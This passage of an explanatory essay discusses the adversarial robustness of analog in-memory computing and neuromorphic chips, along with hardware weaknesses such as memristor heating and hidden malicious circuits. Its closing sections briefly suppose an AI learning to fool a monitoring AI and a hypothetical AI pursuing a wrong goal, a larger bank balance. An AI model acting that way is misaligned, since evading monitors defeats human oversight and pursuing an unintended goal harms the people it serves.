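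The case for robustness is stronger for analog hardware, because its noise is hard for an attacker to predict. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran a conventional image network on an IBM chip with phase-change memory. The chip was harder to fool than digital versions of the network under all three attacks they tried. Two of those attacks don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the results. Attacks were also less effective on the chip when the attacker had full access to it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 4 points.

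The best evidence that hardware can affect robustness comes from an analog chip, but it concerns noise rather than spikes because the chip's network didn't spike. A software model of the chip with random noise added to its calculations was fooled about as often as the chip. A GPU could therefore get much the same protection from added noise, though it would have to generate the noise that the analog chip produces anyway.

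Physical devices also have their own weaknesses. Sorrentino and colleagues describe simulations in which repeated access to some memristors heats their neighbours and corrupts stored values. They also describe the risk of malicious circuits hidden in a chip. However, they note that few researchers have measured attacks of either kind on real neuromorphic chips.

### Altered images and goals

Robustness to altered images matters for safety wherever an AI acts on what it sees, or monitors another AI that could learn to fool it. But the tests described here cover small changes to small photographs. Robustness also includes handling situations unlike anything in a network's training, which these tests don't measure.

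Resistance to adversarial inputs also reveals very little about what an AI is trying to do. Byrnes's hypothetical AI that wants a larger bank balance would be no safer if nobody could trick it into misreading the balance, because it would just pursue the wrong goal more reliably.
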